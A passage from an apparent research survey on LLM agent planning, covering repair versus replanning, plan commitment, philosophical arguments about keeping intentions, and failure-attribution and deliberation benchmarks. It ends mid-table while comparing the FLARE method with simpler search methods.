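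The damage from a broken action depends on how many later actions rely on it. If one of a plan's n actions breaks at random, the agent has to check 1 + R/n actions on average, where R is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or through a chain. Ten independent actions have no such pairs, so the agent checks only the broken one. Two separate chains of five actions have 20 pairs and an average of 3, while a single chain of ten has 45 pairs and an average of 5.5. All else being equal, an agent whose plan is one long chain should switch to replanning after fewer breakages. These averages are upper limits, because a good substitute for the broken action can leave later actions unaffected. For example, the hotel booking still works if the agent finds a later train that arrives in time.

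If planning takes no effort and nobody relies on the old plan, the threshold falls to zero and the agent should replan at every disturbance. In the example, a stability penalty of 0.5 keeps the threshold at 0.4 even when planning takes no effort. This supports the view that coordination is the main reason for a fast language-model agent to keep its plans.

Tewari also considers a series of disruptions. When every revision carries a penalty, the best policy leaves small mismatches alone, so the agent should sometimes continue with a plan it would not choose if starting again. Each repair may also make the plan more awkward, and once this "patch debt" is large enough, the agent should rebuild the plan.

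Measuring the damage also takes effort, so it is worthwhile only if the result could change the agent's decision. If disruptions nearly always wreck most of the plan, and a new plan is better than giving up, the agent can replan every time without checking.

The stability price, σ, is the main difficulty in using the model as a standard. Tewari treats it as a policy choice for whoever deploys the agent, and that choice can determine whether the agent's decision counts as correct. In the example, an agent that makes a new plan at a depth of 0.6 has chosen correctly if σ is 0, but should have handed the task back if σ is 0.5. An evaluator should therefore set σ before looking at the run, based on who had relied on the plan and how much a change would have harmed them. The quality gap is also hard to observe, because an evaluator has to try both repair and replanning on the same disruption.

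### Evidence from disrupted itineraries

Tewari checked the mathematics numerically but ran no experiments with agents. The most relevant evidence Tewari cites comes from *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They took travel itineraries that a user had already accepted and made a flight, hotel or attraction unavailable. Five hundred cases had one disruption. In 125 of these, the user's request required the missing hotel, so the correct response was to report that no itinerary would work. Another 200 cases, all fixable, had two or three disruptions at once.

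The researchers compared three systems. In the replanner, a language model extracted the user's requirements and a constraint solver built a new itinerary, without trying to stay close to the old one. The repair system, a classical planner with no language model, reworked the failed part of the itinerary and widened its search if that didn't help. In the third system, a language model edited the itinerary directly. The table gives results for the two language-model systems with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers measured how much of the old itinerary each system preserved, but only in cases where the system found a valid new one.

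| System | Success, one disruption | Success, several | Preserved, one disruption | Preserved, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanner | 97.0% | 93.0% | 65% | 57% |
| Classical repair | 96.8% | 89.0% | 93% | 87% |
| Language-model editor | 87.8% | 67.0% | 93% | 86% |

These results support Tewari's assumption that replanning changes much more of a plan than repair does. But the replanner had no instruction to preserve anything, so one instructed to stay close to the old itinerary might change much less of it.

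The results are weaker evidence for a threshold. Tewari points out that replanning overtook classical repair only when there were several disruptions and the replanner used its best model, as the theory would predict. But it led by only eight cases out of 200. Both systems succeeded on 167 cases, the replanner alone on 19 and repair alone on 11, a split that could easily arise by chance. Repair also reached a five-minute time limit on 12 cases. Yuan and colleagues warn that the cases with several disruptions used different itineraries, so they can't attribute differences in success to the number of disruptions.

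Planning effort is a bigger problem for the model, which assumes that repairing very slight damage takes almost none. With one disruption, the language-model editor used about 23,500 tokens per case and the replanner about 1,400, although a successful edit usually changed a single item. If other agents show the same pattern, repair saves no planning effort, and the case for it depends on the value of keeping the plan stable. However, the figures depend heavily on how the researchers built each system, and a leaner editor might use fewer tokens than the replanner.

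Some systems were also poor at recognising when to give up. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, both language-model systems correctly reported all 125 impossible cases. But the replanner reported only 68% of them with DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the editor reported only 48% with Qwen 3.8 Flash.

### How far ahead to commit

How often an agent has to revise its plan depends partly on how much it decided in advance. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, from October 2026, compares two policies for an agent that sees only part of its world. A "conservative" agent plans only as far as its observations allow. An "aggressive" agent guesses the missing facts, plans all the way to the goal and replans when an action fails.

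The researchers tested Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B on Coin Collector, in which an agent looks for a coin in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms connect. They also tested DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B on household tasks based on ALFWorld. The models either wrote plans themselves or described the world in a formal language so that a classical planner could find a plan.

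The aggressive and conservative policies had similar success rates. In Coin Collector, aggressive agents that had to guess blindly made far more failed attempts than conservative ones and used only a few fewer model calls. When given accurate statistics about the buildings, such as that one room lies west of another 83% of the time, the aggressive agents needed about 40% fewer calls than the conservative ones, but still made more failed attempts. The conservative agents never received these statistics, so the experiment can't show how much of the reduction in calls came from having the information and how much from committing to a plan based on it.

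On the household tasks, however, the aggressive policy led to fewer failed attempts as well as fewer calls when the models wrote formal descriptions.

The researchers conclude that models treat probabilities almost as facts, because the models wrote likely connections into their formal descriptions as if they had observed them. The format may partly explain this, since the standard planning language has no simple way to mark a connection as 83% likely. The models didn't ignore the numbers, since they relied more on statistics with higher probabilities. The researchers did not test what happens when the statistics are wrong.

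They recommend aggressive planning when good background knowledge is available and mistakes are easy to undo, as with a wrong click on a website, and the conservative policy for something like a laboratory protocol. A compromise is to start with the aggressive policy and switch to the conservative one after a set number of failures. For models that wrote their own plans, this reduced failed attempts and needed almost as few calls as the aggressive policy. An evaluator should apply the same reasoning to a single step. A travel-booking agent does nothing wrong if it guesses which page lists the trains, finds that the guess was wrong and tries another page, but guessing the date before paying for a ticket is a deliberation failure.

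### Is having a plan a reason to keep it?

The accounts above all justify keeping a plan by the time and effort it would take to deliberate again or make the change, or by the disruption to other people's arrangements. Philosophers disagree about whether having a plan is itself a further reason to keep it.

The standard argument against this is the bootstrapping objection. Broome, in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, argues that people can't give themselves a reason to pursue an end just by adopting it, since the end may be pointless or harmful. If they could, a bad plan would become better as soon as someone settled on it. Brunero, in *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*, offers a version of the objection against two views. Schroeder and Korsgaard hold that intending an end gives a person a reason to take the means to it. Scanlon and Chang hold that an intention can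 affect a person's reasons only as a tie-breaker, when there is sufficient but not conclusive reason for each of several options.

Ties are the hardest cases because the merits of the options give no reason to stick with one over the other. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, uses Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. He thinks neither option outweighs the other, and he decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight. Each decision fits something he values, so it is hard to say what is wrong with switching.

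Bratman had earlier proposed that it is irrational to drop an intention while still confident that one's reasons adequately support it. That rule would forbid the switch. Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, objects that this is too conservative. He imagines agents who can deliberate instantly with full information and whose values never change. They wouldn't need to hold on to past decisions, since they could work out what to do at any moment. Ordinary agents keep an intention because it summarises deliberation that they can't keep repeating. They should rely on that summary unless they are now in a better position to decide, and even then the effort of reconsidering may outweigh the benefit.

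Acting on a plan can also break a tie, because the preparations make one option better than the other. If the options are still tied, Ferrero sees nothing irrational in switching once. Staying with a plan only because of what one has already put into it would be the sunk-cost fallacy. Someone who keeps switching will waste a lot of effort, but Ferrero takes this as an argument for a general habit of sticking to plans, which allows exceptions.

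In a 2017 paper, Bratman gives a different reason for sticking with a plan. When people carry out a plan over time, their earlier and later decisions fit together much as the decisions of several people do when they act jointly. Bratman compares this to generations of builders working on one cathedral. The young man who switches governs himself at each moment, but he governs his life over time less fully. If he cares about governing his life over time, he has some reason to keep to his first decision. Other concerns can outweigh this reason, which comes from something he values rather than from the plan alone.

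This argument applies only weakly to a booking agent, whose user wants a good journey and has no obvious interest in whether the agent governs itself over time. Ferrero's account fits better because the burdens it is based on also matter to the user.

Suppose two trains would suit the user equally well. The agent chooses the one at 10:00, then books the one at 10:10 instead. If it had not reserved anything or told anyone its choice, the switch made almost no difference, and an evaluator can ignore it. If it had already sent the user an itinerary with the 10:00 train, the switch is a needless revision because it forces her to change her own arrangements for no gain.

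## How do evaluators find the step where a run went wrong?

An evaluator has to find the right step before judging whether the agent should have changed its plan there. Finding it is hard in a long run because one early mistake can make dozens of later steps look wrong. Failure attribution is the task of naming the step responsible for a failed run and, in a team of agents, the agent that took it. In 2025 researchers began asking language models to do this, and most of them now look for the decisive error.

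### What makes an error decisive

The definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Write Z(τ) = 1 if a trajectory τ fails and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Keep every step before t as it was, replace the mistaken action with a correct one, and let the later actions adjust. Call the resulting trajectory τ′. Correcting the mistake rescues the run if

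Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

A run may contain several mistakes of this kind. If C(τ) is the set of all pairs (i, t) that meet the condition, the decisive error is the earliest of them:

(i*, t*) = the pair in C(τ) with the smallest t

In the first Paris-to-Lyon run, the decisive error is at step 2, where the agent did not compare the train with the flights. In the second run, it is at step 5, where the agent emailed an itinerary that still listed the sold-out train.

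Which step counts as the error depends on what happens after it is corrected. Zhang and colleagues assume that all later actions become correct, whereas *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the same system carry on from the corrected step. Suppose an agent enters a wrong price at step 3 and a wrong date at step 7, and either mistake is enough to fail the task. If every action after step 3 becomes correct, correcting the price rescues the run. If the same agent carries on, it will probably enter the wrong date again, so correcting the price isn't enough, and correcting only the date would leave the price wrong. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) allows for such cases by looking for the smallest set of steps whose correction would rescue the run, though it is tested on runs with a single labelled step.

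In practice, researchers seldom carry out the correction. A human or a model reads the trajectory and judges what would have happened.

### The Who&When benchmark

To test how well models can find the step where a run went wrong, Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The tasks were real-world questions from two existing benchmarks, GAIA and AssistantBench. An algorithm called CaptainAgent assembled 126 of the systems, each a team of GPT-4o agents for one question. Their runs have at most ten steps. The other system, Magentic-One, is a hand-crafted team of five agents that can browse the web and read files. It produced 58 runs of up to 130 steps.

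Three experts divided the runs among themselves. For each run, they named the agent most responsible, the step where the decisive error occurred and the reason. They marked 15% to 30% of their labels as uncertain and discussed these until all three agreed. Each expert then checked another's work. The labelling took 84 hours, partly because the experts had to revisit websites to see whether an agent had overlooked a fact or the site had never contained it. Because only one expert initially labelled each run, there is no agreement rate for the whole dataset.

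The researchers tried three ways of prompting a model to find the error:

- All at once: the model reads the whole run and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the run contains the error, then repeats this on that half until one step is left.

The table gives the results for GPT-4o. Each figure is an average over two groups of runs, one with the correct answer to the question included in the prompt and one without it.

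| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best score for naming the agent was 53.5%, well above chance, but the best for naming the step was 14.2%, less than three points better than guessing. Reading the whole run at once did worse than guessing on the step. On the hand-crafted runs, however, it came within five steps of the labeled step 43% of the time, against 34% for the step-by-step method, so a developer who only needs to know which part of the log to read might prefer it.

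### Scores in 2026

Models and methods have both improved since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the right step in 52.7% of all 184 runs and the right agent in 72.3%, using GLM-5.2. The table compares this with other results on Who&When. It includes recent models prompted directly (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*) and a method that learns from failed runs without step labels (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*). All figures in the table are for naming the exact step. The last column averages the two groups, weighted by the number of runs in each.

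| Source | Method | Model | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Step-by-step prompt | GPT-4o | 20.4% | 7.9% | 16% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Direct prompt | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | 47% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Direct prompt | Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | 44% |
| Rafi and colleagues | Dependency search | MiniMax 2.5 | 46.0% | 25.9% | 40% |
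| Rafi and colleagues | Dependency search | DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.0% | 29.1% | 35% |
| Deng and colleagues | Dependency search | GLM-5.2 | – | – | 53% |
| Jin and colleagues | Trained on hidden states | Qwen3.5-27B | 45.4% | 33.3% | 42% |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | Hidden states, no step labels | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% | 43% |

Scores have clearly risen since 2025, but the 2026 results are hard to rank. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested on half of the runs, and the percentages that Zheng and colleagues report imply test sets of 63 and 28 runs. On the hand-crafted runs, Claude Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.6 Terra by only one run.

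It is also unclear how much the elaborate methods help a strong model. GLM-5.2 found the right step in 27.2% of runs with the old step-by-step prompt, and DeFA nearly doubled that score. GPT-5.6 Terra reached about 47% with direct prompting alone, but Deng and colleagues did not test DeFA with that model.

The step where a run went wrong is still hard to find in long runs. With GLM-5.2, DeFA found it in 45.8% of the Who&When runs with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130 steps.

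Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark from 2026 whose builders inserted errors into runs. DeFA reached 80.3% on 300 of its text runs with GLM-5.2, and ReCast reached 91.4% on 1,251 text runs after training on other runs from the same benchmark. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution scores on them are already close to the maximum. Inserting errors lets the builders know where each one is, but an inserted error may be easier to spot than one an agent makes itself. Random guessing also finds the right step in 26% of the runs that Jin and colleagues used. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the same methods would do on a long run that failed naturally.

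### Searching over dependencies between steps

A judge that examines each step separately tends to blame the wrong one, because a step that repeats an earlier mistake looks as bad as the step that introduced it. DeFA and FALAT try to identify which earlier steps each step relied on.

DeFA first builds a graph of the run. It links each tool request to its result and each delegated task to the step that carries it out, and a model adds links wherever a later step uses earlier content. The model then marks steps that may violate the requirements of the task. For each one, it traces where the information came from and how later steps used it. Finally, the model compares the marked steps by checking whether a correct action was possible at each one and whether that action would have made the run succeed.

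Deng and colleagues illustrate this with a Who&When run in which a team of agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. The web-browsing agent retrieved a ranking at step 12, an agent called Assistant compared the two rankings at step 16, and the team answered five at step 19. The correct count was six.

The graph links these steps as 12 → 16 → 19. Step 19 only passes on the count from step 16, so the error has to be corrected earlier. The table from step 12 correctly lists *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, Assistant counted *Wonder Woman 1984* among the top ten and left out *Demon Slayer*, which was on both lists. Step 16 therefore produced a wrong result from correct information, and DeFA identifies it as the decisive error, which matches the human label.

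If a run is too long to analyse whole, DeFA divides it into segments and gives the model the full text of one segment with summaries of the others. In an experiment with GLM-5.2, removing the links that trace how errors spread between steps lowered the final judge's score from 52.7% to 40.2%, even though the candidate steps stayed the same. With the links, the labelled step was among the candidates in 83.2% of runs, so the judge failed more often because it chose the wrong candidate than because the right one was missing.

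FALAT adds a description of how the task should have gone. A model writes it from the task, the agents' roles and tools, and the wrong final answer, without seeing the steps in between. Rafi and colleagues do this because a failed run can be perfectly coherent once its first mistake is taken for granted. The method then works in four stages:

1. It summarises the run at three levels of detail and picks out steps that conflict with the expected course, or in which the reasoning, action and result don't match.
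2. It labels the links between these steps. A "follow-up" builds on an earlier step, an "error shift" introduces a new deviation, a "correction" repairs one, and a "dead end" leads to output that nobody uses. Other labels mark repetition and steps with no influence on each other. FALAT drops candidates whose effects never reach the final answer.
3. It keeps up to three candidates and asks whether each one introduced its error and whether correcting it would have produced the right answer. It picks the earliest step that passes.
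4. It compares that step with the two steps on either side, arguing for and against each, in case a neighbour fits better.

In the film run, step 16 would be an error shift and step 19 a follow-up. With GPT-5.4-Mini on the algorithm-generated runs, removing the link labels lowered the score from 42.0% to 37.3%, and removing the three-level summary lowered it to 31.7%. The description of how the task should have gone helped on those runs but did not change step accuracy on the hand-crafted ones.

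In both methods, a model predicts the effect of a correction without testing it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made testing possible by collecting 220 failed runs together with working copies of the systems that produced them. A judge that could rerun the system from a suspected step found the right step 33.3% of the time, compared with 30.3% for a judge that could only read the log. Both judges were given the correct answer to the task. This is a small gain for the work of making a run repeatable, although reruns may be more useful for checking the judge's final answer than for searching for the step.

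### Scoring steps from hidden states

A judge model's hidden states may contain useful information that its written answer leaves out. To use this information, Jin and colleagues' method, ReCast, has Qwen3.5-27B read a failed run without changing the model's weights. For each step, ReCast averages the hidden states over the text the agent wrote. It keeps only the layers that best separated the decisive step from other steps in a set of labelled runs.

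ReCast then describes each step by the pattern of activity in those layers and by how far that activity departs from the average step in successful runs. A small network uses the descriptions for the whole run to give every step a score. It learns to score the labelled step above the rest by training on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs. On a new run, ReCast identifies the highest-scoring step as the one where the run went wrong. The score comes without an explanation, so someone still has to read the step to find out what the error was.

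Labelling steps is expensive, while it is often easy to check automatically whether a run failed. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues use this in SOAP, which learns from runs that are known to have failed but have no label on any step. Most steps even in a failed run are ordinary, so the main patterns in the hidden states reflect ordinary behaviour. SOAP finds these patterns with a singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a large table of numbers into independent directions, and keeps a selected band of the directions. Decisive errors tend to align less with this band than ordinary steps do. If q(s) is the average squared alignment of step s, its score is

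S(s) = 1 / (q(s) + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

On its own, this score often picks a step that is too late, because failed retries and error messages look stranger than the plausible mistake that caused them. SOAP therefore passes suspicion backwards. It uses the model's attention, a measure of how much the model draws on earlier text when processing later text, to estimate how strongly each later step depends on each earlier one. The new score is

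S′(s) = S(s) + γB(s)

where B(s) is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how strongly they depend on s, and γ sets how much this counts. Suppose an early mistake scores 0.5, and the only later step that depends on it is the last one, which scores 0.8. With γ = 0.6, the early step rises to 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.98. The last step stays at 0.8 because nothing follows it. SOAP now picks the early step.

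With Qwen3.5-9B, this adjustment raised accuracy on the algorithm-generated runs from 39.2% to 47.6%. Simply penalising later steps raised it only to 40.7%, so most of the gain came from the dependencies. On the hand-crafted runs, the adjustment added only about one point. The method still relies on some labels, because the researchers used a labelled fifth of each dataset to choose settings such as γ and the band of directions.

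Zheng and colleagues tested whether models that often name the wrong step still represent the right one internally. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the decisive step from the hidden states of seven small models. On the algorithm-generated runs, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model named the right step at most 14.3% of the time when prompted, but a probe on its hidden states found it 47.6% of the time. The researchers call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

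They also tried to close the gap by identifying attention heads (small components of the model) that tended to focus on the decisive step, and others that strongly influenced the answer. They then fed the step favoured by the first set into the second, which they call grafting. This raised the same Qwen model's score to 30.2%.

Grafting is some evidence that the information is usable, but the word "knows" may be too strong. The probes were trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark, whereas the prompted models had no such training. Even a probe on a half-billion-parameter model reached 36.5%, so the probes may partly rely on simple cues such as a step's position in the run or which agent wrote it. A fairer comparison would give the prompted models labelled examples too, or test the probes on runs from different systems.

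### Is there one right answer?

All of these scores count one step as correct and every other step as wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) argues that this is a mistake, because experts can reasonably disagree about how the agents should have solved the task. An expert who thinks the team should have searched the web first may blame a different step for the same failure than an expert who accepts a plan that begins with writing code.

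MP-Bench draws on 289 runs of the same kinds of systems as Who&When. Three experts independently examined every step of every run, marked the steps that contributed to the failure, and described what the agent should have done instead. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. Disagreement between experts reached about 60%.

MP-Bench ranks steps by how many experts marked them and compares that ranking with one built from a model's repeated answers. The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives the most weight to the top of the ranking. On the hand-crafted runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and random ranking scored 0.13. On the automatically generated runs, they scored 0.79 and 0.31. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by counting reasonable answers as errors.

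They are probably right that single labels understate what models can do, but the experiment doesn't show by how much. The experts marked every step they thought contributed to the failure, which is a different task from finding the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Two experts could agree on the decisive error and still disagree about several later steps. The ranking score also gives partial credit, so it can't be compared with the percentage of exact matches on Who&When. And scores on Who&When have roughly tripled since 2025 even though it still uses single labels, which suggests that weak models and methods explain much of the original result. A more direct test would score the same model answers against one expert's label and then against all three experts' labels.

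There is also evidence that people can agree on the decisive error. In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) labelled 102 failed runs of coding agents, averaging 52 steps. Two annotators independently chose the earliest decisive step in every run. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78 out of a possible 1.

The researchers then tested the labels on 30 randomly chosen runs by replacing the labelled step with a corrected one and letting the agent continue from there. The annotators wrote the corrections without looking at the reference solution. All 30 runs succeeded, so such corrections probably work for more than 90% of the labels in the dataset. As Wang, Xie and Huo note, this doesn't prove that the labelled step was the only cause. It also doesn't show that the step was the earliest cause, since the researchers didn't try correcting the steps before it. A corrected diagnosis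 or plan may also give the agent enough help to succeed from several points in the run.

The high agreement partly reflects which runs they kept. They started with 500 and removed those with ambiguous task descriptions, then those whose tests checked requirements the task never mentioned, which left 364. Of these, they kept only the 102 that failed exactly one test, because several failed tests could mean several separate errors. Their annotators also agreed on written guidelines beforehand, while In and colleagues deliberately gave theirs no guidance on what a correct approach would be. The two results are therefore compatible. Experts can agree on a single step when the task is clear, the failure is narrow and they share a standard, but many failed runs don't meet these conditions.

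Even on this filtered set, models had difficulty finding the step. The *TrajAudit* method hides tool output that seems irrelevant, makes a first guess from the failed test and lets a model open the hidden parts as needed. It found the exact step in 52.0% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 55.9% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Some disagreement may also come from missing information. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues judged that this makes it impossible to attribute failures reliably in at least 21% of its runs. In their own dataset, which includes this information, agreement between independent annotators was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale similar to kappa. When they hid the agents' inputs and the description of the system from a judge model, its accuracy in identifying the step fell from 30% to 17%. An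 evaluator should therefore save everything an agent received before looking for a better attribution method. Without that record, the evaluator also can't tell whether an agent ignored new information or never saw it.

### Why the earliest step can hide a missed revision

Finding the step where a run went wrong doesn't settle whether the agent deliberated badly or failed to revise its plan, because that depends on what happened earlier. At step 16 of the film run, Assistant had the correct table and misread it, and nothing suggests that it was keeping an earlier answer. If it had settled on five films before the table arrived and kept that number, the same wrong count at the same step would have been a missed revision.

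Current benchmarks rarely record whether an error came from poor deliberation or from failure to revise a plan. Who&When Pro sorts errors into types such as hallucinations and wrong tool parameters, which could occur in either case. Even these types are harder to identify than the step. With GLM-5.2, DeFA found the right step in 80.3% of the 300 text runs but the right type of error in only 41.0%. *RecordRoute* (2026) labels the type of error separately from its location, so an evaluator could add the distinction between deliberation and revision.

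Picking the earliest step also means that counts based on these labels understate how common missed revisions are. In the case where the agent overlooked the train to Lyon and then paid for a flight despite a new baggage fee, correcting either step would have made the run succeed. Both steps are in C(τ), so the benchmark records only the earlier one, the poor choice. The rule can pick a missed revision only if the original choice was not a mistake, as with the train that later sold out, or if correcting that choice would not have been enough.

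The labels in Who&When fall early. Counting from zero, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues put the average decisive step at 3.0 in algorithm-generated runs, which average 8.7 steps, and at 15.2 in hand-crafted runs, which average 51.6. We would expect averages like these if the rule were hiding later errors, but they don't prove that it is, because agents may make their worst mistakes early.

Hindsight can make the bias worse. In the second Lyon run, the agent would also have sent a correct itinerary if it had chosen the 17:00 train at step 2. Choosing the earlier, cheaper train was sensible at the time, but the formal definition of an error in *TrajAudit* depends only on whether another action at that step would have led to success. Its guideline for annotators is stricter, counting a step as an error only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction. *CoLFA* (2026) addresses hindsight more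 directly by instructing the judge model to assess each action against the information available at that step.

Other rules for choosing the step lead to different labels. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When, and looked for the origin of each failure, the earliest departure from a correct state that led to it. *CoEvo-RSI* describes the decisive step as the one where failure becomes unrecoverable. Chen and colleagues also ask when failure became inevitable, but they take each agent's role into account. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through, they blame the checker, because the run could still have been saved until then.

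This last rule is better for studying missed revisions, but it has the opposite bias, since it can hide the poor choice that made a revision necessary. To count both failures, an evaluator should record every step whose correction would have rescued the run, and what the agent knew at each of those steps.

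## How are errors in considering and choosing options measured?

Labels on failed runs rarely show whether an agent deliberated badly, so researchers also test deliberation directly. They give a model fixed information, ask it for a plan or a next action, and compare the answer with a known best answer or run it through a checker. In the simplest tests, the model starts without a plan and learns nothing new before it answers, so a wrong answer can't come from failing to revise a plan.

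As in the Paris-to-Lyon booking, an agent can give a wrong answer because it overlooked a good option, misjudged its result or weighed it badly. To know what to fix, an evaluator has to measure separately how well the agent generates options, predicts their results and chooses among them.

### Ten plans for one journey

In an invented example, a user in Lyon has to be at the airport by 17:00 and wants to spend as little as possible. The agent has a map, the fares and the timetables. The best plan is to walk to the station and take a €17 tram, which gets her there at 16:40. A taxi costs €60. The evaluator asks the agent for a plan ten times. Each time, the agent lists its options, estimates an arrival time for each and picks one.

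The tram appears in seven of the ten lists. In two of those seven, the model adds up the walk and the wait wrongly, concludes that the tram will be late and picks the taxi. In the other five it gets the arrival time right. It then picks the tram four times and the taxi once, because the taxi is faster. The share of good plans is

7/10 × 5/7 × 4/5 = 4/10

Three of the six bad plans came from errors in generation, two from prediction and one from choice, but the score of 40% doesn't show this. Asking for more plans would help with generation. If each attempt has a 70% chance of listing the tram, independently of the others, then k attempts include it at least once with probability 1 − 0.3ᵏ, which is 91% for two attempts and 97% for three. But more attempts help little if the model lists the tram and then chooses the taxi.

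These counts depend on the written lists, which may omit options the model considered. An evaluator can rely less on the lists by supplying part of the answer. She could add the tram to every list and measure how often the model gets the tram's arrival time right, then supply the correct times as well and see which option it picks. If it now picks the tram every time, its errors arose before the final choice.

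### Whole plans and next steps

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 4,209 planning cases in which the models didn't carry out any actions. In the whole-plan cases, the model receives a request and a set of tools and writes a complete plan, with every tool call and the reason for it. In the step-by-step cases, it receives the record of a partly finished run, including the results so far, and predicts the next one to three actions. Another model judges the answers using a reference plan.

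The researchers made some cases harder by adding two to ten distractor tools, which look relevant but don't help. In others, they replaced a tool's result with an error and added a substitute tool. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models. The last column shows how often each model switched to the substitute when a tool returned an error.

| Model | Whole plan | Next steps | Whole plan, without → with distractors | Switched to substitute |
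|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 77.4% | 77.3% → 55.4% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 80.1% | 77.2% → 69.9% | 78.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 77.3% | 79.3% → 67.0% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 66.6% | 53.3% → 40.2% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.8% | 60.2% | 30.7% → 29.7% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 57.6% | 26.7% → 21.4% | 42.3% |

All 12 models did better on next steps than on whole plans. This is partly because a long plan has more places to go wrong, and partly because a model writing a whole plan has to anticipate tool results, while the step-by-step cases include the real ones.

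Adding distractors comes closer to testing choice, because the tools the task needs are still available. Distractors lowered GPT-5's score by 22 percentage points on whole plans but only about 7 on next steps. The weakest models' scores fell little, probably because they were already failing most of the cases.

When a tool was broken, GPT-4o most often tried another tool that was not the substitute, while Gemini 2.5 Flash called the broken tool again in 24% of cases. Qwen3-VL-235B switched to the substitute as reliably as the leading models, even though it wrote few correct complete plans. The error message is a kind of new information, but it appears in a run the model didn't produce, so the model isn't abandoning its own plan. Tests that change a task midway are better suited to measuring plan revision.

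A plan can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the options considered. A plan that correctly picks the tram would still fail if the user had asked to approve every purchase and it bought the ticket without checking. Breaking an instruction or constraint like this was GPT-5's most common error in whole plans, affecting 16.4% of them. Sun and colleagues sort errors into six types, including faulty logic, misuse of tools and invented facts, but these don't correspond to generation, prediction and choice. Their reference plan is only one workable solution, so they tell the judge to accept others, but it may still mark down a sound plan that looks unusual.

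Better evidence of poor deliberation comes from asking a model to check its own plan. InternVL3.5-241B got 22% of a set of whole plans right at first, 29% after reviewing them, and 51% after reviewing them with a list of the six error types. It received no new facts about the task, so many of its original mistakes fit the definition of a deliberation failure. For next steps rather than whole plans, reviewing its answers with the list lowered its score from 79% to 72%, so more deliberation doesn't always help.

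Some of the improvement may come from fitting plans to the judge's criteria. In a separate experiment on τ²-bench, which tests conversational agents, Gemini 3 Pro criticised GPT-4o's plans using the same error types, and GPT-4o revised them. The share of plans judged correct rose from 35.0% to 65.5%, but when GPT-4o carried out the plans, its average reward rose only from 0.56 to 0.63.

### Looking past the next step

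Prediction matters most when the best first step looks unattractive. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that a model reasoning step by step picks whatever looks best at the moment, and that this can fail badly on long tasks. In their proof, the model scores action a above action b, but a leads to nothing, while b leads to a reward of M one move later. The model picks a and gets nothing. Since M can be any size, there is no limit to how much the model can lose.

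Beam search, which keeps the B best partial plans at each step, has the same weakness. It drops b if B + 1 dead ends all look better. A model that simulates one move further finds the reward and picks b. But a model that simulates k moves can still miss rewards that lie just beyond them. Over a task of H moves, it can miss ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋ rewards, or three in a ten-move task with k = 2.

To test the argument, Wang and colleagues used questions whose answers lie several links away in a graph of facts. Every graph contained a path to the answer, so the agent always had a good option. They changed only how the agent picked each link, keeping the model (Llama 3.1 8B by default), the agent design and the scoring the same. They also built "myopic traps", which are links that score well immediately but lead somewhere worse.

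The paper's method, FLARE, simulates several moves ahead, has a model compare the resulting paths, and uses those comparisons to revise its estimate of how good the first move is. It makes only that move before planning again. The table compares FLARE with simpler methods.

| Method | Chose a trap at the first move | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring next link | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
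| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
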